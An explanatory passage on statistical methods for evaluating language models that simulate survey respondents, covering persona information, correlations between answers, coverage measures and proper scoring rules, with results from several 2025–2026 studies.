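When a description barely lowers a model's loss, either the description contains little information about the answer or the model isn't using it. Testing a single model can't show which. In one example, owning a car lowers support in the city and raises it by the same amount in the countryside. A regression that adds one effect for region and another for car ownership would measure no usable information in car ownership. A regression that lets the effect of car ownership differ by region would measure 0.24 bits. Both estimates are correct, because the amount of usable information depends on the type of model.

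The usual solution, as with the digital twins, is to fit a statistical model that predicts real people's answers from the same description. If the description improves this model's predictions much more than the language model's, it contains information that the language model didn't use. If it improves neither model's predictions much, the description is probably uninformative, although a more flexible model might still find something useful in it.

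In an early comparison of this kind, *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) first used regressions on ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Facts about the raters, mostly demographics but sometimes attitudes and habits, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings, while differences between the texts explained up to about 70%. By contrast, similar facts explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

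Hu and Collier then gave language models personas based on 600 respondents to that election survey and had the models answer 21 of its questions. One of the best models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, explained about 81% as much variance as a regression did. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models often explained almost none. Hu and Collier concluded that persona prompts can't reliably simulate different raters on most of these text datasets. The main obstacle was that the personas contained too little information. Hu and Collier's regressions left out interactions, such as that between region and car ownership, so the personas may contain somewhat more information than the percentages suggest. The models they tested are also several generations old.

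When personas improve a model's predictions, the source of the gain needs checking. In one experiment on tweets rated for toxicity, adding personas raised the share of variance in the ratings that Llama 2 explained from 17% to 40%, but facts about the raters explained only about 3%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better predictions of how people in general would rate each tweet.

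More recently, Wang and colleagues found both problems in the same data. They gave eight of each person's earlier answers to 11 open models and a regression, with and without the person's demographic profile. Adding the profile lowered the median model's Brier score for predicting individuals by only 3% on the Pew survey and 1% on the other. The regression improved slightly less, so the profile added little once the earlier answers were available.

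Adding the profile reduced the regression's error on differences between groups five to six times as much as it reduced the language models' error. With the profile, the median language model reproduced 42% of the real differences on the Pew survey, and the regression reproduced 82%. The language models therefore did not use most of the information the profile contained about these differences.

These two findings are compatible because even accurate group forecasts can say little about individuals.

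The language models also relied heavily on the demographic label. In the Pew survey, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. Wang and colleagues swapped people's profiles but left each person's earlier answers in the prompt. The median model's forecasts then differed by 51 points when grouped by the income shown in the prompt, but by only 2 points when grouped by real income. Checking whether a model reproduces known group differences would not reveal this reliance, because with correct profiles the stated and real incomes are the same.

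### Label shares and individual labels in one competition

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition tested systems on two targets using the same ratings. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes its four datasets, which cover irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. In Task A, systems had to predict the share of raters who chose each label for a text, and in Task B, the label each rater chose.

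The table gives the irony results for some of the teams. The distance is the sum of the gaps between predicted and actual shares, and lower is better in both columns.

| System | Task A: distance | Task B: error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 28.9% |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 30.0% |
| McMaster | 0.439 | 31.1% |
| *Most frequent answer* | 0.518 | 31.6% |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 31.9% |
| BoN Appetit | 0.466 | 41.4% |
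| PromotionGo | 0.428 | Did not enter |

Seven of the nine teams that entered Task A for irony beat the baseline, which predicted the most frequent set of shares for every text. In Task B, only Opt-ICL was significantly better than always predicting the most frequent label. BoN Appetit's predicted shares were 10% closer to the real ones than the baseline's, but it made almost a third more errors about individuals. PromotionGo tied for first place on shares without using any information about the raters.

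The contrast comes partly from the measures. A better estimate of how ironic a text seems will usually improve the predicted shares, but it affects the error rate only if it changes which label is most likely. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that having 506 raters also made individual labels hard to predict. On paraphrases and sentence inference, where the same four people had rated almost everything and explained their choices in writing, the best system cut the error on individual labels from 0.362 to 0.080 and from 0.345 to 0.124, respectively.

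*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won both tasks. The system puts as many of a rater's past ratings into the prompt as will fit, an average of 16 to 35, and predicts the probability of each label. For Task A, it averages these predictions over the people who rated the text. Removing parts of the prompt had the following effect on errors in Task B.

| | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
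|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Without demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| With only one past rating | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |

Demographics made a significant difference only for irony, and the difference was small. Using only one past rating made the results worse on every dataset in both tasks, significantly so in seven of the eight cases. This agrees with the results for value profiles.

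The three leading systems all predicted individual labels first and then combined them into shares. One of them, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), came second in both tasks. Leonardelli and colleagues see this pattern as a sign that modelling individual raters also improves predictions of the shares. That benefit may be specific to this competition. An irony text had about five raters on average, and the systems knew who they were, so the shares depended partly on which people had rated it. In a survey of thousands, individual quirks largely cancel out, so the advantage of modelling individuals would mostly disappear.

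Every rater in the test data was also in the training data. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), earlier research found that models with a learned code for each rater did no better on new raters than models that used only the text. Sorensen and colleagues' experiments showed that prompts with past ratings can work for new raters, but those raters must have already rated something.

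## Which answers go together in the same person

In a Pew survey from September 2019, 56.4% of respondents had a retirement account and 30.0% had debt from medical bills. Based on those figures alone, the share with both could be anything from 0, if the groups didn't overlap, to 30.0%, if everyone with medical debt also had a retirement account. A model can therefore forecast both shares exactly and still simulate a population in which far too many or too few people have both.

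### How much the shares leave open

For any two answers with shares p and q,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share of people giving both ≤ min(p, q).

The upper limit holds because a combination can't be more common than either of its parts. The lower limit holds because the share of people who give at least one of the answers, p + q minus the overlap, can't exceed 100%. These limits, called the *Fréchet bounds*, are narrow only when opinion is lopsided. If 90% of people support one policy and 80% support another, between 70% and 80% support both. If each policy has 50% support, the overlap can be anything from 0 to 50%.

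Multiplying the shares gives the overlap that would occur if the answers were unrelated, which is 16.9% for retirement accounts and medical debt. The *odds ratio* measures how far real answers depart from this:

odds ratio = (share giving both × share giving neither) / (share giving only the first × share giving only the second).

The odds ratio is 1 for unrelated answers, above 1 if they tend to occur together, and below 1 if they tend not to. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 0.48 for these two answers, which puts the actual overlap at about 13%.

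Information about a third question may not help much in estimating how many people gave both of two answers. In the same survey, 52.1% of people had credit-card debt and 40.6% had a car loan. Wu and Xiao calculated how common each debt was among people with and without investments, and assumed the two debts were otherwise unrelated. This gave an estimate that 21.2% of people had both, almost the same as multiplying the two shares, but the actual figure was 28.0%.

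The problem grows quickly with the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, but the shares of people answering yes to each question provide only 20 numbers.

### Forecasts from one known answer

Wu and Xiao tested how well a model fills in the missing information. They used 20 yes-or-no questions from five Pew surveys and Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every answer option. In the simplest test, Jev forecast how people who said yes to one question would answer a second, and made a separate forecast for people who said no.

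These forecasts might beat a single forecast for everyone just because their average is closer to the true share. Wu and Xiao ruled this out with a control. Let r(a) be the share of people who gave answer a to the first question and q(b | a) the model's forecast of answer b among them. The control gives everyone the average of those forecasts:

m(b) = Σ r(a) q(b | a).

It has the same shares as the model's forecasts on both questions but no association between the answers, so any difference in score must come from the association.

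Jev's forecasts beat this control on all eight pairs of questions in the comparison. For example, knowing whether someone thought the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests helped predict whether they thought corporations make too much profit. But beating the control did not mean that the forecasts got the strength of the association right.

| First answer | Second answer | Odds ratio in the survey | Odds ratio from Jev |
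|---|---|---|---|
| The economy is unfair | Corporations make too much profit | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| The economy is unfair | Labour unions have a positive effect | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Race relations will improve by 2050 | Public education will improve by 2050 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Has credit-card debt | Has a car loan | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Has traditional values | Men and women have similar workplace strengths | 0.48 | 0.05 |

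Of the 13 associations that Wu and Xiao examined, Jev made six too strong and seven too weak, although a few were close.

In the last row of the table, giving Jev the answer about traditional values made its forecasts worse. Among men who said they had traditional values, 56% thought men and women were good at similar things in the workplace, but Jev forecast 16%. Among other men, 78% thought so, and Jev forecast 81%. The real difference between the two groups of men was 22 points, but Jev forecast 65. Among women, the real difference was 10 points, and Jev again forecast 65. Both forecasts more than doubled the real difference, so ignoring the answer about traditional values would have given a better Brier score. Telling Jev that the survey dated from September 2017 did not fix the problem.

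### Forecasts that depend on the order of the questions

To simulate a whole person, a model can answer one question, then use that answer to predict the next. The order in which it fills in the answers should make no difference. If one joint distribution P lies behind the forecasts, then for people who gave answer a to the first question,

P(b | a) × P(c | a, b) = P(b, c | a) = P(c | a) × P(b | a, c).

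Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a person has credit-card debt and a 60% chance that someone with credit-card debt has a car loan. Together, these imply that 30% of people have both. If the same model gives a 40% chance that a person has a car loan and a 90% chance that someone with a car loan has credit-card debt, these imply that 36% have both. The two figures contradict each other, so at least one of the four forecasts must be wrong.

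Jev was reconstructing answers that respondents had already given, so the order in which it reconstructed them should not have mattered, even though real people's answers can also depend on the order of the questions.

Wu and Xiao tried both orders on two sets of three questions. The two simulated populations differed by a total variation distance of 8.8% for the questions about debt and 11.9% for the questions about race relations. Random variation between Jev's replies is unlikely to explain this, since the distances stayed above 6% for every combination of the three replies they collected per request.

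An evaluator can run this check without knowing how real people combined the later answers. If the two simulated populations are a distance D apart, at least one of them is at least D/2 from the real population. For the race questions, this meant that at least one order had an error of 6.0% or more. The actual errors were 30.7% and 24.2%.

Getting the same result in either order is weak evidence of accuracy. Predicting the second and third answers each from the first alone, as if they were otherwise unrelated, always passes this test. On the race questions, this method had an error of 23.1%, which is slightly better than either sequence but still poor.

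A forecast can also improve overall and still be far off on the combination a researcher cares about. Using the generated answer about credit-card debt to predict car loans reduced the error over all combinations from 15.3% to 13.5%, but the forecast share of people with both debts was 16.1%, far below the actual 28.0%. Someone studying financially vulnerable households should check that share directly.

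Wu and Xiao chose some of the questions after seeing earlier results and tested only one version of one model. Their cases show that these errors occur, but not how common they are.

### Correlations across a whole questionnaire

When a survey has dozens of questions, researchers usually calculate the association between every pair, once for real people and once for simulated ones, and compare the two sets. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, did this for 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken the World Values Survey. GPT-5.4 answered as each person 30 times, given 14 demographic facts about them. It answered the questionnaire either in separate pieces ("slow" sampling) or all at once ("fast" sampling).

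The study measured association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for a perfect relationship. The table shows how closely the simulated associations followed the real ones. Resampling the real respondents gave correlations of at least 0.998.

| | Correlation with real associations: slow | Fast | Average error in strength: slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.167 | −0.123 |
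| Ethics | 0.57 | 0.69 | +0.060 | +0.018 |

Fast sampling did better on both topics and cost half as much. On average, the associations between answers were too weak on immigration and slightly too strong on ethics, but the errors on some pairs were large. For casual sex and sex before marriage, the real association was 0.40, while fast sampling gave 0.88.

These results make the model look better than it is, because Lam and colleagues had to leave out questions on which GPT-5.4 gave the same answer for every persona, such as whether theft or taking bribes is ever justifiable. Cramér's V is undefined for those questions. Only 78 of the 171 possible pairs of ethics questions remained.

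#### Opinions that are too tightly ordered

Political scientists say that a belief system has high *constraint* when one opinion predicts the others well. If all opinions followed a single left–right scale, for example, someone's view on taxes would predict their view on abortion. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. It measured how much of the variation in answers the best single scale could explain. The models' answers had substantially more constraint than real people's, overemphasised this main scale and lacked the weaker patterns that cut across it. Controlling for demographic traits reduced constraint much more for the models than for real people, so the models probably derived many opinions from the same few traits.

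Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern on their 15 European attitude questions. They estimated how many independent scales would produce the observed spread of answers, and got 9.7 for real people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. Part of the gap may come from noise in real answers, which weakens the correlations between them. A higher number is also not always better, since 15 unrelated answers would give a score of 15.

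*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that models given little information about a person reduce real variety to a few simplified types. Its benchmark covers life events, health and marriage as well as attitudes.

Models don't always make opinions too orderly, since the associations in Singapore and in some of Jev's forecasts were weak. They can exaggerate the connection between two questions that sound related and miss a connection between two debts.

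#### Correlations between group averages

Some tests correlate the average answers of groups instead of the answers of individuals. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) uses average answers to World Values Survey questions for ten groups, such as women, Germans and conservatives. If groups with a high average on one question also tend to have a high average on another, the two questions are positively correlated. The score is the correlation, across all pairs of questions, between the real correlations and the simulated ones.

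One study compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, represent a group. OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 trained further on posts from each group's Reddit forum, came closer to most groups' answer shares than Phi-3 with a persona in the prompt. The persona prompts did better on the correlation score, with 0.158 against OpinionGPT's 0.090. Both scores are very low compared with the 0.999 for two random halves of the real respondents.

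Inferring which answers go together in the same person from group averages risks the ecological fallacy. Suppose a population is half urban and half rural, and each of two policies is supported by 80% of urban residents and 20% of rural residents. The group averages are perfectly correlated. But by the Fréchet bounds, between 60% and 80% of urban residents and between 0% and 20% of rural residents could support both policies, so the correlation across individuals could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.

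Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, prove that this kind of score can't detect such differences. Take the simulated people in one group and shuffle their answers to the first question among them, then shuffle their answers to the second question in a different way, and so on. Each group still has the same answers to each question, so its averages don't change. The correlations between group averages depend only on those averages, and the score depends only on those correlations. The score therefore stays exactly the same, even though every simulated person now has a random mix of the group's answers. ∎

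Shuffling the real respondents' answers in this way would still give a perfect score of 1. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses information about individuals and suggest simulating each person's complete set of answers instead.

### The respondent coverage gap

Kumagae and Kaneko propose a measure that compares complete sets of answers. It represents each person as a point defined by their answers to 100 questions. The distance between two people is the average of their distances on each question. For questions with ordered answers, the distance is the gap between the two answers divided by the largest possible gap. For questions with unordered answers, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. For example, if two people are two steps apart on a five-point scale and belong to different religions, their distances on those two questions are 0.5 and 1, which average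 0.75.

Let H be a set of real people, G a set of simulated ones, and δ(u; S) the distance from person u to the nearest other person in set S. The *respondent coverage gap* is

RCG = 95th percentile of δ(u; G) / 95th percentile of δ(u; H),

where both percentiles are taken over the real people u in H. The numerator is large if some real people have no simulated person close to them. The denominator shows how far apart real people are from each other. A value of 1 means that the simulated people cover the real ones as well as a fresh sample of real people would.

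#### Six models on two surveys

The test used US respondents from the World Values Survey (2,594 people) and the 2024 American National Election Studies (5,453 people). Kumagae and Kaneko grouped them into overlapping cells, such as women aged 30 to 39, defined by up to eight attributes, and kept cells with at least 100 people. This gave 730 cells in the first survey and 603 in the second. For each cell, six models simulated 100 people, answering one question at a time with up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt.

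They also built three baselines from the real answers in each cell.

- *Independent answers* draws each answer separately from the real shares, so nothing connects one answer to another.
- A *Gaussian copula* also reproduces the correlation between each pair of questions. It draws a set of correlated random numbers, one per question, and converts each into an answer so that the shares come out right.
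- A *two-class model* assumes that the cell contains two types of people, each with its own answer shares.

In the table, "corrected" means that Kumagae and Kaneko changed some of the model's answers until its shares matched the real ones in every cell.

| | World Values Survey | Corrected | Election survey | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 1.370 | 1.232 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 1.353 | 1.178 |
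| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 1.347 | 1.217 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 1.332 | 1.194 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.346 | 1.202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 1.277 | 1.198 |
| *Independent answers* | 1.158 | | 1.250 | |
| *Two-class model* | 1.105 | | 1.143 | |
| *Gaussian copula* | 1.041 | | 1.091 | |
| *Another real sample* | 1.001 | | 1.000 | |

Every model did worse than drawing each answer independently. This comparison favors the baselines, because they used the real answers in each cell and the models did not. The corrected figures are a fairer test of the combinations, since they give the models the right shares too. After correction, all six models beat independent answers, which suggests that their answers go together in partly realistic ways, but none came close to the copula.

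The correction may understate what the models captured. It changes each answer without regard to the person's other answers, which can break up realistic combinations.

Comparing answer shares would not have revealed these differences. On the World Values Survey, the three baselines and the corrected models all had an average Jensen–Shannon distance between 0.08 and 0.11 from the real answers, while their coverage gaps ranged from 1.04 to 1.16. Independent answers also scored 0.994 on Williams and colleagues' correlation measure, out of a best achievable score of about 0.995.

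#### Two ways to miss people

Reversing the numerator gives a second ratio, based on the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one, which shows how a model fails. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.72 on the World Values Survey, so its simulated people were close to real ones. Together with its high coverage gap, this suggests that it kept producing typical people and missed the unusual ones. On the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.21, so some of its simulated people had combinations of answers unlike anyone's in the real sample.

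Larger models did somewhat better, but not consistently. On a smaller set of cells, the coverage gaps on the two surveys were 1.199 and 1.262 for GPT-5.4, 1.238 and 1.250 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 1.161 and 1.266 for independent answers. Giving models all of a simulated person's earlier answers reduced the gap for all six models on both surveys, and two results were then clearly better than independent answers. No setting beat the copula. The test did not include the best models of late 2026.

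#### Weaknesses of the measure

The coverage gap depends on how many people a model simulates, because adding a simulated person can reduce the distance between a real person and the nearest simulated one but can't increase it. On the smaller set of World Values Survey cells, the gap for independent answers fell from 1.161 with 100 simulated people to 1.003 with 10,000. That is almost a perfect result, even though the answers had no realistic connections to each other. The copula reached 0.847, which looks better than the result for real people. Comparisons are therefore fair only when the number of simulated people is the same.

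It is also not a proper score. Suppose 90% of people give one set of answers and the other 10% give the opposite set. Ten randomly chosen people will all belong to the majority 35% of the time, leaving the minority uncovered. If a model wrongly makes the two types equally common, ten simulated people will miss one of them only 0.2% of the time, so the wrong distribution covers people better than the true one. Copying the real respondents exactly would give a coverage gap of 0, although the ideal value is supposed to be 1.

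Because the formula uses the 95th percentile, a group that makes up less than 5% of a cell could be missing entirely with little effect on the result. The results also depend on the percentile chosen. At the 50th percentile, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 12B and Llama 3.3 70B all did better than independent answers on the World Values Survey, because they covered typical people well.

Finally, the measure doesn't pair each person with a forecast. Any simulated person in a cell can cover any real one, so swapping whole sets of answers among the cell's personas doesn't change the score. A model could have a perfect coverage gap and still fail to predict which 35-year-old woman holds which opinions. Testing that requires comparing each woman's forecast with her own answers, as when predicting individuals one question at a time.

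### Proper scores for whole sets of answers

Weather forecasters face a similar problem when they predict temperatures in many places at once, and have developed proper scores for it. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) explains that scoring each quantity separately can't distinguish forecasts that differ only in how the quantities are related. This limitation applies even to a Brier score calculated for each person, if the evaluator scores one question at a time.

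The *energy score* compares a person's answers y with random draws X and X′ from the forecast for that person:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

The double bars are the straight-line distance, and E is the average over draws. The score is strictly proper, and lower is better. The first term rewards draws close to the person's real answers. The second compensates forecasts that are spread out because the person is hard to predict. Without it, a model would do best by always giving a central answer.

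The *variogram score* looks at the gaps between a person's own answers:

VS = Σ ( |y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p )²,

where the sum covers all pairs of questions and p is a number that the evaluator chooses, often 0.5. With yes-or-no questions, p makes no difference, and each term is the Brier score for a forecast that the person will answer the two questions differently.

Suppose 35% of people support two policies, 35% support neither, 15% support only the first, and 15% support only the second. The table compares three forecasts that a model could give to everyone. In the second, the share supporting each policy is correct, at 50%, but the two answers are unrelated. In the third, 70% support both policies and 30% support only the first.

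| Forecast | Brier, one question at a time | Energy | Variogram, per pair | Logarithmic, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.21 | 1.88 |
| Unrelated answers | 0.250 | 0.427 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Everyone supports the first | 0.395 | 0.620 | 0.21 | infinite |

The Brier score for single questions can't distinguish the first two forecasts. The energy score can, but it is only 3% worse when a forecast ignores a correlation of 0.4, a difference that sampling noise can easily hide. Studies of weather forecasts found the same insensitivity to wrong correlations, which is why Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015. That score is 19% worse when the forecast treats the answers as unrelated.

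The variogram score has the opposite weakness. It gives the third forecast a perfect result, although half the public opposes the first policy. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) notes that the score doesn't change when every forecast value shifts by the same amount, so it is proper but not strictly proper. The score also needs answers on comparable numerical scales, so it can't be used for questions such as religion. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) recommends using several proper scores together. For a survey, it is sensible to combine the variogram score with a Brier score for each question.

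Both scores compare a person's answers with the forecast for that same person, so assigning forecasts to the wrong people usually worsens the scores. Both also require several simulated versions of each respondent. Lam and colleagues generated 30. With only a few questions, an evaluator can instead treat each combination of answers as a separate option and calculate an ordinary Brier score, as Wu and Xiao did for sets of three questions.

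#### Training on complete questionnaires

The logarithmic score is the simplest choice when a model reveals its probabilities. By the rules of probability, the score for a whole questionnaire is the sum of the scores for each answer, given the earlier ones:

−log P(y₁, …, y_m) = −Σ log P(y_j | y₁, …, y_{j−1}).

It works for answers of any kind, including unordered ones.

Developers can also use the logarithmic score of complete questionnaires for training. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) describes a system called FR-LLM that learns how common each answer is separately from which answers go together. One model learns to predict single answers from a person's background. A second is trained to minimise this score, with the questions in random order. The second model then generates 16 candidate questionnaires for each person, and the system adjusts each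 one's chance of selection until the overall share of each answer matches the first model's forecasts. Because the system selects whole questionnaires without editing single answers, it mostly preserves the combinations. With only two questions, this kind of reweighting leaves the odds ratio unchanged.

The table shows errors on European Social Survey questions about personal values, in countries left out of training. The system and the methods compared with it all used Qwen3.5-9B. The first two columns use a Jensen–Shannon measure. The third shows the error in a standard measure of how consistently people answer related questions.

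| Training method | Single questions | Combinations | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.493 |
| Each question with earlier answers, in fixed order | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
| FR-LLM | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

Training on one question at a time gave accurate answer shares, but the simulated people were unrealistic. Adding their earlier answers made them much more consistent but made the answer shares less accurate, which also raised the error on combinations of answers. FR-LLM avoided this trade-off and had the lowest errors on both combinations and consistency in all 12 of Huang and colleagues' comparisons. These measures all compare populations, so they don't show whether a simulated questionnaire resembles the answers of the person whose background was used to produce it.

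FR-LLM learned from more than 28,000 real questionnaires, and few developers will have that many for their own topic. When it learned from only 1,000, its error on combinations of answers was 0.022 for questions left out of the training, compared with 0.042 for a model trained on one question at a time. Both had the same error on single questions.

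## What each metric rewards

The average, correct, reversed and exaggerating models are simple enough to score by hand on the common metrics. As before, 80% of the 50 urban residents and 20% of the 50 rural residents support the policy. The average model forecasts 50% support in both groups. The correct model forecasts 80% among urban residents and 20% among rural residents, the reversed model 20% and 80%, and the exaggerating model 100% and 0%.

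| | Average | Correct | Reversed | Exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between overall shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean distance within groups | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic score, in bits | 1 | 0.72 | 1.92 | infinite |
| Hit rate of the likeliest answer | 50% (a tie) | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Correlation with answers | undefined | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
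| Squared correlation | undefined | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Lower is better in the first four rows, and higher is better in the last three.

All four models score perfectly in the first row because each forecasts 50% overall. The second row is the total variation distance between each group's forecast and its real answers, averaged over the two groups. This metric ranks the models correctly, but it tests only the groups the evaluator chose.

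The correct model ranks first on both the Brier and logarithmic scores. The exaggerating model ranks second on the Brier score but last on the logarithmic score, because it assigned probability 1 to its predictions and some of them were wrong.

The hit rate is the share of people who gave the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. For urban residents, that answer is "support" whether the forecast is 100%, 80% or 51%, so the correct and exaggerating models have the same hit rate.

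The correlation is the covariance between forecasts and answers divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 0.6 for both the correct model, 0.09 / (0.3 × 0.5), and the exaggerating one, 0.15 / (0.5 × 0.5), because stretching every forecast away from the average by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. Ahn and colleagues note that predictions can therefore get a perfect score on their measure, de-meaned R², without matching anyone's answer. Squaring the correlation also gives the reversed model the same score as the correct one. The average model's correlation is undefined because its forecasts don't vary.

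Most published evaluations use measures like the one in the first row. Of the 52 papers Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only average answers and 11 checked how answers were distributed.

### One sampled answer per person

Many studies have the model answer once as each person instead of giving probabilities. This changes the ranking. In the table, each model draws one answer at random from its forecast, or two in the last row.

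| | Average | Correct | Reversed | Exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 68% | 32% | 80% |
| Correlation with answers | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.60 |
| Brier score, treating the answer as certain | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Share of people for whom two answers are both wrong | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The correct model picks "support" for 80% of urban residents, but not necessarily for the 80% who do support the policy. It is right 68% of the time. The exaggerating model picks "support" for every urban resident and is right 80% of the time. Accuracy therefore rewards stereotypes, because a model scores higher by treating every member of a group as typical than by reproducing the disagreement within it.

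Li and colleagues derive the size of this incentive. If a share p of a group holds the majority view, moving one percentage point of a model's probability to that view raises its expected hit rate by 2p − 1 points. With p at 80%, moving ten points raises the expected hit rate by six points.

Correlation has the same problem. Sampling adds random variation to the correct model's answers, which lowers its correlation from 0.6 to 0.36. The exaggerating model's answers don't vary between samples, so its correlation stays at 0.6. The Brier score also has this problem if the evaluator treats a single sampled answer as a forecast of 100%. The correct model then scores 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by predicting the overall shares for everyone.

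The solution is to ask at least twice. Waghmare and Ziegel give a formula for estimating some proper scores, including the Brier score, from two or more sampled answers, without any bias from the number of samples. For a yes-or-no question it is

share of sampled answers that are wrong − ½ × share of pairs of sampled answers that differ.

With two answers per person, this is 1 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. If the model says "yes" with probability p and the person said yes, the chance that both answers are wrong is (1 − p)², which equals the Brier score. The last row of the table therefore repeats the Brier scores computed from the models' probabilities, and the correct model again ranks first.

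Averaging several answers and scoring the average as a forecast is less reliable. With m answers per person, the correct model's expected Brier score is 0.16 + 0.16/m, so it beats the exaggerating model only when m is greater than four. With exactly four answers, the best-scoring probability for urban residents would be 90%, rather than the correct 80%.

Other scores can have the opposite bias. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson, 2014) studied the logarithmic score of weather forecasts, each made by fitting a normal distribution to a few simulations. Without a correction, the score favoured forecasts that were too spread out, and it improved when the forecaster ran more simulations. With five simulations, it was almost 40% worse than the score of the distribution they came from. For European summer temperatures, a large set of past temperatures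 could outscore a smaller set of simulations from a physical model. With the correction, the physical model scored better regardless of the number of simulations.

The logarithmic score is a poor choice for sampled survey answers because it is infinite whenever none of the samples matches the person's answer. It works better with token probabilities or stated percentages.

How to read the spread of a model's predictions also depends on whether it gave probabilities or single answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports accuracy, correlation for each question, and the ratio of the predictions' variance to that of real answers. The ratio shows whether the predictions are too similar or too varied. For single sampled answers, the target is 1, and all four models reach it. For probabilities, 1 is the wrong target, because the exaggerating model reaches it while the correct model's ratio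 is only 0.36 (a variance of 0.09 for its forecasts, compared with 0.25 for the answers).

Scoring a model's most likely answer instead of its probabilities often doesn't change a study's main conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) scored models both ways. Adding a demographic profile improved base models' average results on both measures, by 0.014 for the match between distributions and by 0.032 for the most likely answer. The effect had the same direction on both measures for 14 of 16 groups, but for people with a college degree, the profile improved only the match between distributions.

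### Three tests for a metric

Three tests show whether a metric can reveal who believes what.

1. *Shuffling.* Does the score get worse when the evaluator gives each person's forecast to someone else?
2. *Overall shares.* Can a model with information about people beat a forecast that gives everyone the overall shares?
3. *Propriety.* Do the true probabilities for each kind of person get a better expected score than any other forecast?

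| | Shuffling | Overall shares | Propriety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between overall shares | No | No | No |
| Mean distance within groups | Between groups only | Yes | With large groups |
| Hit rate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correlation with answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brier and logarithmic scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation-matrix error | No | Yes | No |
| Respondent coverage gap | Not within a cell | Yes | No |

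The answers assume a model whose forecasts are correct and differ between people. For such a model, any metric that passes the third test also passes the other two, because shuffled forecasts and overall shares both differ from the truth and so must score worse. The first two tests are still useful because evaluators can run them on real models, whose forecasts are never exactly right.

#### Shuffling

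Shuffling changes the average Brier score by twice the covariance between forecasts and answers. It worsens the correct model's score from 0.16 to 0.34 and the exaggerating model's from 0.20 to 0.50, and leaves the average model's unchanged. It improves the reversed model's score from 0.52 to 0.34, a clear sign that this model's forecasts run opposite to people's answers. Shuffling also lowers the reversed model's squared correlation from 0.36 to about 0, the same drop as the correct model's, so the two models look equally informative on that metric.

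The exaggerating model loses more from shuffling than the correct one (0.30 against 0.18). The size of the change shouldn't be used to rank models, because it partly measures how confident their predictions are.

Shuffling is also a good check on claims that personas improve a model. When Wang and colleagues gave models a person's own earlier answers, adding a stranger's profile made the models worse at reproducing differences between groups. On the Pew survey, the median model reproduced 22.6% of real group differences without a profile and 11.6% with a stranger's.

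#### Overall shares

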